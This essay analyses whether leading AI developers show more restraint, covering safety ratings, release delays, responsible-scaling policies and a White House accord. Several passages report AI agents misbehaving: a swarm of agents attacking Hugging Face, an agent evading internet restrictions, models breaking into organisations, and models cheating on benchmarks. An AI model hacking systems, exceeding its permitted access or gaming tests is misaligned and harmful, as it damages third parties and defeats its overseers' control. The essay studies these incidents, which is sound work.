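A company that publishes more will probably score better even if it is no safer. In SaferAI's July 2025 ratings, a score of 0% on a criterion meant that the company's framework did not mention it, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Stelling and colleagues warn that a company's practice may differ from its written commitments. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor safety work and has to assume official reports are truthful.

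The five companies that answered the institute's survey took the top five places. For the first time, xAI did not answer, and it fell from fourth to seventh, although the reviewers also had serious complaints about its products. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports Mistral's objection that the method penalises developers of open-weight models.

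Leaving out the index's information-sharing area does not change the top four. Averaging the letter grades in the other five areas gives Anthropic 2.4, OpenAI 2.0, Google DeepMind 1.8 and Meta 1.0, with no other company above 0.7. But the grades in those areas also rely heavily on what companies disclose. The grades for current harms depend more on benchmark tests and reported incidents, and the gap between the top four and the rest is much smaller there. Z.ai and Alibaba each received a C−, just below OpenAI and Google DeepMind and above Meta.

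Direct tests of models partly avoid the disclosure problem. In December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker covering 17 benchmarks, one of which measures how often a model cheats to score well without doing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, but it comes from Google's lighter line. Google's newest large models did best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the content they read. These attacks succeeded against them in 2.3% and 2.5% of cases, compared with 94.3% for an open-weight Nvidia model.

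The leading companies did better in these results, but that may be because a more capable model is better at following its instructions or noticing that it is being tested, rather than because its developer was more cautious.

A developer with better safety practices can still create more risk if its model is much more dangerous. Suppose a leader's safeguards stop 95% of misuse attempts and a follower's stop 50%. If each successful misuse of the leader's model does 30 times as much harm as one of the follower's, the leader's model causes three times as much total harm from the same number of attempts. The index does not measure this. Its reviewers gave Anthropic and OpenAI a D+ for existential safety, the highest grade any company received in that area, and several described both companies as "racing towards recursive self-improvement".

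### Money, culture and position

Larger budgets probably explain some of the difference between leaders and followers. Thorough model testing and long surveys require staff, and the leading companies have plenty. But Meta and Alibaba are also very large and scored far lower, so money alone is not enough. Local regulation also matters. The index's reviewers thought the Chinese companies' scores largely reflected the rules they operate under.

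Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of concerns about safety, and Anthropic was already ahead in safety ratings when it was behind in capability. The Future of Life Institute published its first index in December 2024, when OpenAI's o1 was at the top of Epoch AI's capability index. According to IEEE Spectrum, as quoted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, Anthropic received a C and the other five companies, including OpenAI, received a D+ or lower. Causation could also run from safety to capability, if a reputation for safety helps a company recruit researchers and win business customers.

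Following one company as its position changes is a better test. Anthropic was behind OpenAI in late 2024 and at or near the front in 2026. Its index grade rose from C to C+ by December 2025 and then stayed there, although the institute changed some indicators in between. SaferAI scored Anthropic's framework lower in July 2025 than in October 2024. According to the 2026 index, its four highest-rated companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause.

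## What have leading developers done when they met dangerous capabilities first?

Safety ratings cover a company's practices as a whole. How a developer responds when its newest model turns out to be dangerous is a more direct test of whether a lead makes it careful. Leading developers faced this situation a few times before 2026 and repeatedly that year. When they held something back, it may have been because their lead gave them time to wait, because an accident or a government forced them to, or because waiting did little harm to their business and brought good publicity.

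### GPT-2 and the first Claude

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but published only a small version because it feared misuse. Tech Trenches points out that Dario Amodei led the research team that built the model. That August, two researchers published a model the same size as the full GPT-2, and OpenAI released the full version in November. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz says that GPT-2 was harmless in hindsight but that the concern was reasonable, because OpenAI did not yet know what effect such a text generator would have. The nine-month delay did the company little harm, since it had no commercial product at the time.

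Anthropic had a working version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, but didn't release it until March 2023. The explanation for the delay comes from Anthropic itself. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that waiting hurt the company commercially, which is plausible given how quickly ChatGPT grew. But Anthropic was ahead only of publicly available chatbots. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, also in March 2023, so it probably had the stronger model in-house by the autumn of 2022.

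### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it did not offer the model to the public. Quartz (2026) reports that, according to the company, Mythos could find and exploit software flaws on its own, better than all but the most skilled human researchers. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic also published a 244-page model card, its first for a model that customers could not buy.

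Anthropic gave only selected cyber defenders access to Mythos itself, through *Project Glasswing*. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft and Nvidia. About 50 organisations took part in April, and Anthropic later extended the programme to roughly 150 more. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

Anthropic's staff had the model from 24 February. The public first got a model of this class 15 weeks later, on 9 June, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, which AM.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026) describes as a version of Mythos 5 with added safeguards. That wait was somewhat shorter than the four months given in press accounts. Only Anthropic was supposed to have the model for the first six weeks, and only Anthropic and its partners for the other nine. However,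 Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day of the announcement.

How much of its lead Anthropic gave up by waiting depends on the rival. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had similar cyber abilities about six and a half months after Anthropic's staff first had Mythos, so a 15-week wait used up a little over half of that lead. OpenAI was much closer. By April it had GPT-5.5, which also made an exceptional jump in AISI's cyber tests, so Anthropic's cyber lead over OpenAI may have been shorter than the wait. Amodei's claim that the wait used up much of Anthropic's lead seems easier to accept for Chinese companies than for OpenAI.

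Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* reports that OpenAI officials had a similar plan to give a new cybersecurity product only to a small group of partners. It also reports that the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve warned large banks about the risks from Mythos.

The same article raises the possibility that companies now call a model dangerous as a way of calling it powerful, and that the talk of danger hid a shortage of computing power. A shortage is plausible, because Anthropic's annualised revenue had more than tripled since the end of 2025, to over $30 billion, and its customers were using its chips. That would explain a small launch, but it explains less well why Anthropic picked cyber defenders and then opened access once it had stronger filters. Anthropic could also have had more chips by June, so the timing doesn't show whether filters or chips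 led it to open access.

Mowshowitz believes Anthropic about the danger. The company had publicly identified numerous bugs, and the biggest technology and security firms had joined the programme, so he thinks an invented threat would soon have backfired. This is a good argument that the capability was real, since the partners could check whether Mythos found genuine flaws. But they had no way to tell whether Anthropic would have sold it in April if the company had had enough chips.

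Anthropic could also afford to wait. The $100 million in credits was less than 1% of its second-quarter revenue, and sales of its existing models were growing quickly. Its main cost was what customers would have paid for Mythos during those weeks, which outsiders can't estimate well.

### Who suspended Fable 5?

General access lasted three days. On 12 June the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic said that to comply it had to switch off both models for every customer, presumably because it had no quick way to sort users by nationality. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 remained available.

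Anthropic complied with the order but objected to it. It said officials had heard of a possible jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and had described it only orally. According to Eastern Eye's *Anthropic's 'most powerful' AI model suspended days after debut*, the company reviewed demonstrations and found a few minor, already known weaknesses that other public models could find without a jailbreak. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the order disproportionate and argued that the same standard could halt every new release in the industry.

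Almost all of this account comes from Anthropic, because officials did not publicly explain their concerns at the time. Anthropic and the government were already in court over the Pentagon's decision to call the company a "supply chain risk". The order may have been partly political, or the jailbreak may have been more serious than Anthropic admitted. The government later lifted the export controls on Mythos 5, and according to a notice on the page for Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company restored access for a set of American organisations with the government's approval.

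The suspension of Fable 5 made poor marketing, since it took a new product away from paying customers over Anthropic's protests. Some critics had suspected aggressive marketing when the company promoted Fable 5 as its most powerful public model. Despite the suspension, Amodei proposed a law in November that would let the government block releases, but through a defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

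### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed accidents. In July, Hugging Face detected an intrusion into its data-processing systems. About a week later, OpenAI announced that its AI was responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The break-in happened during a test of the models' hacking skills. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

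According to Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the investigation also found that OpenAI had for months been training models that could reach what was in effect a shared message board. OpenAI discovered this only after the attack. It was at or near the front of the field during those months, but it could not use that time to study a problem it had not noticed.

OpenAI then announced, in August, a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

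OpenAI began a broader pause in September, after its agents had already misbehaved. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that an agent in training had got around limits on its internet access. OpenAI said it would stop all other training of its most capable models, along with evaluations and other work in which those models use tools. It gave no end date and said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause to different incidents, in which agents had probed US government websites.

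The attack also led competitors to disclose their own problems. Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. Meta disclosed a similar break-in the following week. Google did not disclose that Gemini had hacked three companies in May until 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

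In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) urged every frontier company to act as if the attack had happened to it. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is his own forecast, but the attack itself is the best-documented case in the record because the victim detected it independently and METR investigated it.

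### Two versions of Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra after recognising a serious danger. On 7 August it warned that it could not rule out the model reaching "Critical", the highest level for cyberattack in its safety policy, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet tighter controls. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached that level. Two days later it began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI said that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities.

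OpenAI had little lead over Anthropic. Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos since April, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5 only 19 days after Astra's launch. If OpenAI had held back the whole model for months, many customers would probably have gone to Anthropic. By holding back only the hacking ability, OpenAI could sell the rest of the model straight away. This loses much less revenue than a delay, but it protects the public only as long as users can't get past the filters.

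OpenAI treated the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, differently, halting the rollout it had planned for October. The halt became public on 28 September. OpenAI's own researchers had raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour. The company may have held the model back entirely because a filter that refuses dangerous requests from users does much less against a model that exceeds its instructions by itself.

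The news came from a *Wall Street Journal* report on the company's internal tests, so it was probably not a publicity exercise. But the decision may not have hurt OpenAI much, because it was still selling GPT-6 Astra, and by November Mowshowitz was already comparing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, with Anthropic's newest model.

### Google's Gemini 4

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and restricted access to it at first, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). Companies limit early access for reasons that include danger, chip shortages and ordinary customer trials, so the restriction alone is weak evidence that Google was being cautious.

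In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google said the company was seeing early signs of AI improving itself. Google still released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, Freedom Bunker reports. The last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents, according to Google. Google therefore seems to have had the same reason to slow down that Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave, but it did not announce a delay comparable to the training delay Anthropic had disclosed in its prospectus 23 days before Neon came out.

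### Amodei's list

Amodei was replying to Nathan Calvin when he defended Anthropic's record in October. Their argument followed the leak of a safety bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Washington. Tech Trenches reports that the draft would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have overridden some state rules. Calvin thought Anthropic's response to criticism of the bill avoided the main issue.

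Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. According to Constantin, they included the delay in releasing Mythos, strict filters against biological weapons, its part in California's safety law SB 53 and its refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled firms. Amodei said Anthropic had seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for bioweapons.

Of these four, only the wait over Mythos clearly involved giving up part of a lead. The biological filters annoy customers whether or not Anthropic is ahead. SB 53 also binds Anthropic's competitors, so supporting it puts the company at less of a disadvantage than adopting the same rules alone would. Turning away Chinese-controlled firms costs Anthropic revenue, but it also benefits commercially if Chinese rivals slow down.

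A chief executive defending his company will naturally cite the decisions that make it look good. Mowshowitz, judging Anthropic's whole record, thinks the company sometimes does the right thing despite a short-term disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice.

### The six-week delay

Most recently, Anthropic has held back on training as well as release. It postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. Amodei said that no security incident or specific concern prompted the decision.

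Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic is using the delay to move staff to safety work, replace outside software with its own, and improve its training data. It has also built restricted computing clusters that should make its model weights harder to steal. Before adopting major new training methods, it is checking whether they are safe and leave a model easy to monitor. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied in January. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* adds that the company is holding back some frontier models from general release until it can detect misuse better.

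Research continues through smaller experiments, and UA.News reports that Amodei expects these to make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time. Lifland's group estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Anthropic also kept selling new products, releasing Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

Anthropic had little or no visible lead when it announced the delay on 30 November. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was about level with Fable 5.2, and Google had just released Neon. A company that delays only when it is comfortably ahead would not have delayed then. Anthropic may have had an unreleased model that put it further ahead, or it may have decided that the danger justified falling behind.

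No competitor announced a matching delay that day. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a statement calling for limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. Tech Trenches notes that the statement included no numerical limit, timetable or means of enforcement.

Investors reacted well to Anthropic's announcement. The shares closed 15.9% higher, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But index funds were buying shares at the close, so the closing gain is little better as evidence of investors' reaction than the morning's 7% rise.

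### Can anyone check the dates?

Outsiders have only Anthropic's word for the original training date and the new one, and Tech Trenches adds that the company will decide for itself when the security work is finished. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models in capability research has the same problem, since Amodei did not say that anyone would check or publish a log.

Anthropic disclosed the delay in a prospectus dated 26 October, before the original November start, so it did not invent the story after missing the date. Tech Trenches accepts that the schedule really changed, given the legal risk of a false prospectus. The prospectus described a delay of "more than a month" to protect Anthropic's model weights from theft, while the later essay described a delay of at least six weeks that also served alignment. Both accounts can be true, but the later one is more flattering to Anthropic.

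Independent evaluators could settle more of this. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, studying how fast its models were improving, and Amodei writes that embedded evaluators have since begun work there. Evaluators could compare old planning documents with the actual start date. They would also need to check whether the chips, data and software would have been ready in November, because large projects often run late for ordinary reasons and a company could describe a late delivery of chips as a safety pause.

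Tech Trenches also argues that Anthropic's warnings keep coming close to its product launches and fundraising. The September essay appeared ten days before Opus 5.5, and the November essay 11 days after the stock market listing. But Anthropic has so many such events that this proves little. They included the release of Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the prospectus on 26 October, the new Fable and Mythos models on 9 November and the listing on 19 November. Of the 91 days from September through November, 70 were within 11 days of at least one of these four events, so an essay published on a random day in that period would have had a 77% chance of being that close to one.

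In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto found that readers' interpretations of the September essay ranged from a marketing ploy before the listing to a proposal that did not go nearly far enough. Amodei could be sincerely worried and his company could also benefit from his saying so.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Lead at the time | What the company held back | Apparent cause | Best evidence |
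|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | About six months, until others matched its size | Full model, for nine months | OpenAI's caution | Public release dates |
| First Claude, 2022 | Ahead of public chatbots, probably behind GPT-4 | Whole model, until March 2023 | Anthropic's choice | Anthropic's account |
| Mythos, 2026 | Perhaps under two months over OpenAI in cyber, over six on Z.ai | General access, for 15 weeks | Anthropic's choice | Partners saw the capability, but not the motive |
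| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Unclear | All access, three days after launch | US government order | Anthropic's notices and the later lifting of controls |
| OpenAI's training pauses | Unclear | Some training in August, more in September | Accidents | Hugging Face and METR for the attack, OpenAI for the first pause's dates |
| GPT-6 Astra | Little or none over Anthropic | Advanced hacking abilities | OpenAI's safety policy | OpenAI's account |
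| GPT-6.1 Astra | Little or none over Anthropic | Planned October release | Poor results in internal tests | Press reports |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Unclear | Wider access at launch | Unclear | Google's announcement |
| Anthropic's next model | None visible over OpenAI | Start of pretraining, for at least six weeks | Anthropic's choice | Prospectus and essay |

The table gives some support to the view that a lead makes it easier for a developer to hold back. Among the voluntary delays with known lengths, the longest came when rivals were months behind, while OpenAI launched Astra two days after confirming the danger, when Anthropic was close. But companies had far less money at stake in 2019 than in 2026, which could also explain this pattern. Anthropic's training delay is evidence against the view, because the company waited without a visible lead.

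Some of the most drastic steps followed accidents or government orders. A government ordered Fable 5 off the market, and OpenAI stopped training after its agents had broken into other people's systems or got around their limits. No developer in the table voluntarily withdrew a model from general sale. When companies acted voluntarily, they usually withheld a new model or capability from the public while their own researchers kept working. Anthropic's training delay is the main exception, though smaller experiments continued during it.

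This fits a leader's incentive to keep its newest model available for its own research. It also means the voluntary delays mostly reduced the risk of misuse by outsiders, and did less to reduce the risk of a model causing harm inside the company or during testing, where the Hugging Face attack began.

Marketing alone doesn't explain most of the cases well. OpenAI's accidents were embarrassing, and the news about GPT-6.1 Astra came out through the press. The low cost of holding back explains more, since Anthropic kept selling its older models while it withheld Mythos, and OpenAI sold Astra without its most dangerous abilities. A developer that can hold back part of a product, or rely on revenue from the previous one, doesn't need a long lead to be careful in this limited way.

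The evidence is weakest for the decisions that matter most to the argument for leading. Hugging Face could confirm that OpenAI's agents had attacked it, but nobody outside Anthropic can yet confirm why the company waited in 2022 or moved its training date in 2026. The table also includes only cases that became public. A company might have quietly shelved a dangerous model, or released one without mentioning the danger. Google said nothing about Gemini's break-ins for four months, which suggests that some cases of both kinds could be missing.

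## Do developers' safety policies make restraint depend on their lead?

Developers made most of these decisions case by case, but they have also published policies that set out in advance when they will hold back. Some of these promises apply only if competitors are far behind or equally careful.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains an early version of the idea. OpenAI worried that the last stage of building artificial general intelligence would become a race with no time for safety. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any other safety-conscious project with good values that came close to succeeding first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of that project succeeding within two years.

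OpenAI's Charter commits it to stop competing with a careful developer that is close to building AGI first, so that the leader can take its time. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a competitor is careful enough and close enough to qualify. If two developers both have this policy and each expects to build AGI first, neither has to stop competing.

### Anthropic's lead clause

Anthropic's newer policy instead puts the burden of restraint on the leading developer. The main pledge in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) did not mention rivals. It was a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptably low. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced that pledge with three commitments that depend on competitors.

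| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To delay development and deployment as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' safety, delaying as needed |
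| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these commitments covers the case that worries people most, a careless competitor close behind, so Anthropic promises no delay there. It also promises none when it can't tell how close or careful its competitors are, because the commitments require clear or strong evidence. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its judgement. The clause also doesn't define a "significant lead" in months.

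The clause applies only to very advanced models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, keeps the wording about leads but redefines the threshold. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because AI is automating the research, and seems likely to accelerate further. METR's uncertain estimate of a doubling suggests that Anthropic may be close to the threshold, but the company does not appear to have announced crossing it.

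None of Version 3.0's four capability thresholds covers cyberattacks, so the lead clause didn't require Anthropic to hold back Mythos over its hacking ability. The clause also didn't clearly require the six-week training delay, which Anthropic announced when it and OpenAI were about level. So far Anthropic has been more cautious than the clause requires, but competitors and the public can't rely on this continuing.

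Some of Anthropic's promises do not depend on what others do. It says it will maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, and publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. But for models that can automate AI research, it promises much less than it recommends for the industry. It recommends security that could stop well-resourced states, and controls that even a company's chief executive couldn't get around. Its own promises include ambitious security research, detailed logs of its AI development and tests of its models' behaviour.

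In April, Anthropic added to its policy that it remained free to pause in any circumstances, including when the clause doesn't require it, and called this a clarification rather than a change of substance. Under version 3.4, Anthropic will "strongly consider" pausing in cases outside the three commitments. A competitor can infer little from this about what Anthropic will do. A more specific policy may follow, since EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic's October roadmap calls for a framework on the speed of development by January 15.

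### Why Anthropic dropped the old pledge

Anthropic's main reason for withdrawing the promise is that total risk depends on every developer. If it paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies "would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic withdrew the promise because it expected to have to choose between pausing and continuing, but it acknowledged that no careless competitor had yet forced that choice.

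*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes a second reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. This gave Anthropic an incentive to avoid such declarations, and so to give a misleading picture of the risk.

The new policy weakens that incentive without removing it. Anthropic still takes on new duties if it decides a model is highly capable, and it now also has to judge how large its lead is. A company that wanted to continue could understate either the model's ability or its lead. Anthropic's risk reports are supposed to explain its decisions to continue, so outsiders should at least see some of the reasoning.

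Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, argues that the old pledge was less firm than people thought. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might if other developers didn't make similar commitments. But he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause alone. One commenter cites an earlier description of such commitments and argues that a promise to delay "if needed" would be an odd way of saying "unless others are not also delaying".

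Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives some support to both views. Its summary contains no exception for competitors' actions, but a footnote says that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent measures. Anthropic could also rewrite the pledge, which made it much weaker than a contract or a law.

### Two developers who think they are level

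Suppose developers A and B both adopt Anthropic's lead clause. Each is about to finish a highly capable model and needs another six months to show that it is safe, and each believes the other is equally far along.

Neither developer has clear evidence of a lead, so the first commitment doesn't require either to delay. The second commitment doesn't help, because neither has done the work needed to argue that its model is safe. Both therefore go ahead six months too early while following their policies. This can happen even if each would have waited had it known that the other would wait.

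It can also happen if A is four months ahead but doesn't know it. Companies keep some of their best models in-house, so A may not have the clear evidence of its lead that the clause requires.

Now suppose A does know that it is four months ahead, and counts a lead as significant only if it is longer than two months. A stops development to work on safety while B keeps going. After two months, B is only two months behind and A's commitment lapses, with a third of the safety work done. If the lead is L months, the safety work takes S months and the shortest significant lead is w months, the clause guarantees that A can finish only if

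L ≥ S + w

In this example, A needs an eight-month lead. American frontier companies are usually no more than a few months apart, so a commitment like this would probably lapse early unless the safety work were quick. A long lead over Chinese developers wouldn't help, because the first commitment applies only if no competitor at all is close.

The second commitment could resolve this, because A would have to match B's safety before continuing if B did the six months of work first and could prove it. But B would risk being overtaken while it did the work, and A might not believe the result. Independent evaluators could help convince A. The risk of being overtaken is harder to address, because B loses the time even if its safety evidence is good.

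### The case for a conditional promise

An unconditional promise to pause can increase the total risk if it hands the lead to someone less careful. Suppose a careful leader has a 10% chance of causing a disaster if it continues, and a 5% chance if it pauses and stays ahead. If the pause lets a careless competitor take over, the chance is 30%. Pausing is then better only if the chance of losing the lead is below 20%, because

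0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%

This is a good argument for taking competitors into account, but it doesn't justify every lead clause. With these numbers, a developer that thinks it has a 10% chance of being overtaken should pause, because pausing reduces the risk from 10% to 7.5%. But that developer may not have "clear evidence" that nobody will catch up soon, so a clause that requires such evidence can excuse it from a pause that would make everyone safer.

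Defenders of conditional promises can also argue that nobody would keep an unconditional one. Anthropic replaced its pledge before any competitor had tested it, and all four companies with the highest safety ratings have weakened or dropped pledges to pause. A modest promise that a company keeps under competition may do more good than a strict one that it rewrites when the promise becomes hard to keep. But one advantage of the old pledge was that Anthropic had to change it in public. Under the lead clause, Anthropic can stop delaying once it privately concludes that its lead is no longer significant, although it might have to explain itself later in a risk report.

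Amodei made a broader promise in his November essay, writing that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This promise doesn't depend on Anthropic's lead, but it is a remark in an essay rather than a commitment in the policy. In the same sentence, he also insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a condition to its safety policy that lets its safeguards depend on what competitors release. Under *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), the company "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". Fortune (2025) reports that this condition drew criticism.

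According to All Global News' *OpenAI May Loosen AI Safeguards Amidst Competition*, OpenAI would loosen its safeguards only after confirming that the risk had really changed, announcing the adjustment and checking that it did not substantially increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. This rules out matching a careless competitor's level, but "more protective" could mean only slightly better.

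The reasoning is much stronger for misuse than for accidents. If a hacker can get the same help from a competitor's unprotected model, OpenAI's filter prevents fewer attacks but still annoys legitimate users. For accidents, suppose two developers each have an independent 10% chance of losing control of a model. The chance that at least one does so is 19%. If one reduces its chance to 2% while the other's stays at 10%, the combined chance falls to about 12%. A more careless competitor would raise the combined chance, but the first developer's precautions would still reduce it. A competitor's bad safeguards are therefore a poor reason for a developer to relax the containment and monitoring of its own models.

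Monitoring also takes enough computing power to give a company a reason to relax it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% computing overhead.

A release that might trigger the clause has probably already happened, since Z.ai published GLM-5.3 with weak safeguards. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any adjustment in response.

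The clause may soon change. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version when it classified Astra as Critical. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's sandboxes, filters and monitoring. OpenAI does not seem to have published a replacement framework by the end of that month, so the 2025 clause appears to remain in force.

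Other companies have used related conditions. Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that some safeguards do little for society unless all relevant developers adopt them, and that its own adoption might depend on theirs. In the framework Meta published the same month, a model reached the highest risk level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. That test is strictest for the first developer to release a dangerous model, because later models count as less of a problem once a similar one is available.

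### What the White House Accord adds

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence applies the same commitments to leaders and followers. President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four "layers of controls and audits", under which each company agrees to:

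- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and make sure they don't hack into other systems
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls
- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the work and receive the reports.

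The companies also agreed to meet and develop common standards. But according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and prescribes no single testing method. The auditors check whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", not whether they are strong enough, so a company with a weak filter could pass if the filter worked as designed.

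The Accord also sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI and, as Gan notes, carries no penalties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Companies have agreed to fix problems they find, but not to stop training in the meantime or to wait for a competitor to fix the same problem.

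External audits could still make conditional promises work better. In the example of A and B, an auditor trusted by both could confirm that B had finished its safety work, and A would then have to match it. But under the Accord's commitments, the auditors' reports go to each company's own board, and the company doesn't have to show them to its competitors. The commitments also don't cover how close each company is to its next model, which A and B would need to know before either could claim a lead.

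## Does one developer's restraint buy time or only change who leads?

No law or agreement yet makes competitors slow down together, so a developer that holds back usually does so alone. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued in June 2026 that holding back alone achieves little. One company could pause immediately, but that "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider discussion that is missing between companies and governments. If the least cautious developers caught up in the meantime, everyone could be less safe. Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Tech Trenches called this a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse.

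People who want the leader to pause anyway answer that a pause delays the most dangerous models for as long as the lead lasts. They add that giving up sales shows governments and rivals that the danger is real.

Whether a pause buys time or changes who leads depends partly on how long the pause is compared with the lead. If the leader stops while its nearest rival keeps its pace, the best model anyone has stops improving until the leader resumes or the rival catches up. The delay therefore equals the pause or the lead, whichever is shorter. With a four-month lead, a three-month pause delays the frontier by three months and leaves the leader one month ahead. A six-month pause delays the frontier by four months and leaves the leader two months behind. If the two companies are level, a pause by one of them delays nothing.

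Anthropic's claim is therefore true of pauses longer than the developer's lead. American companies are usually only a few months apart, so most pauses long enough to make much difference would exceed that lead.

If the leader slows down, though, its rivals may slow down too, because they learn from it. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months. But it estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted, because Chinese companies would have no newer American models to copy and no new American algorithms to use. A halt by one company might not slow them as much, because if Anthropic stopped, for example, they could still learn from OpenAI and Google.

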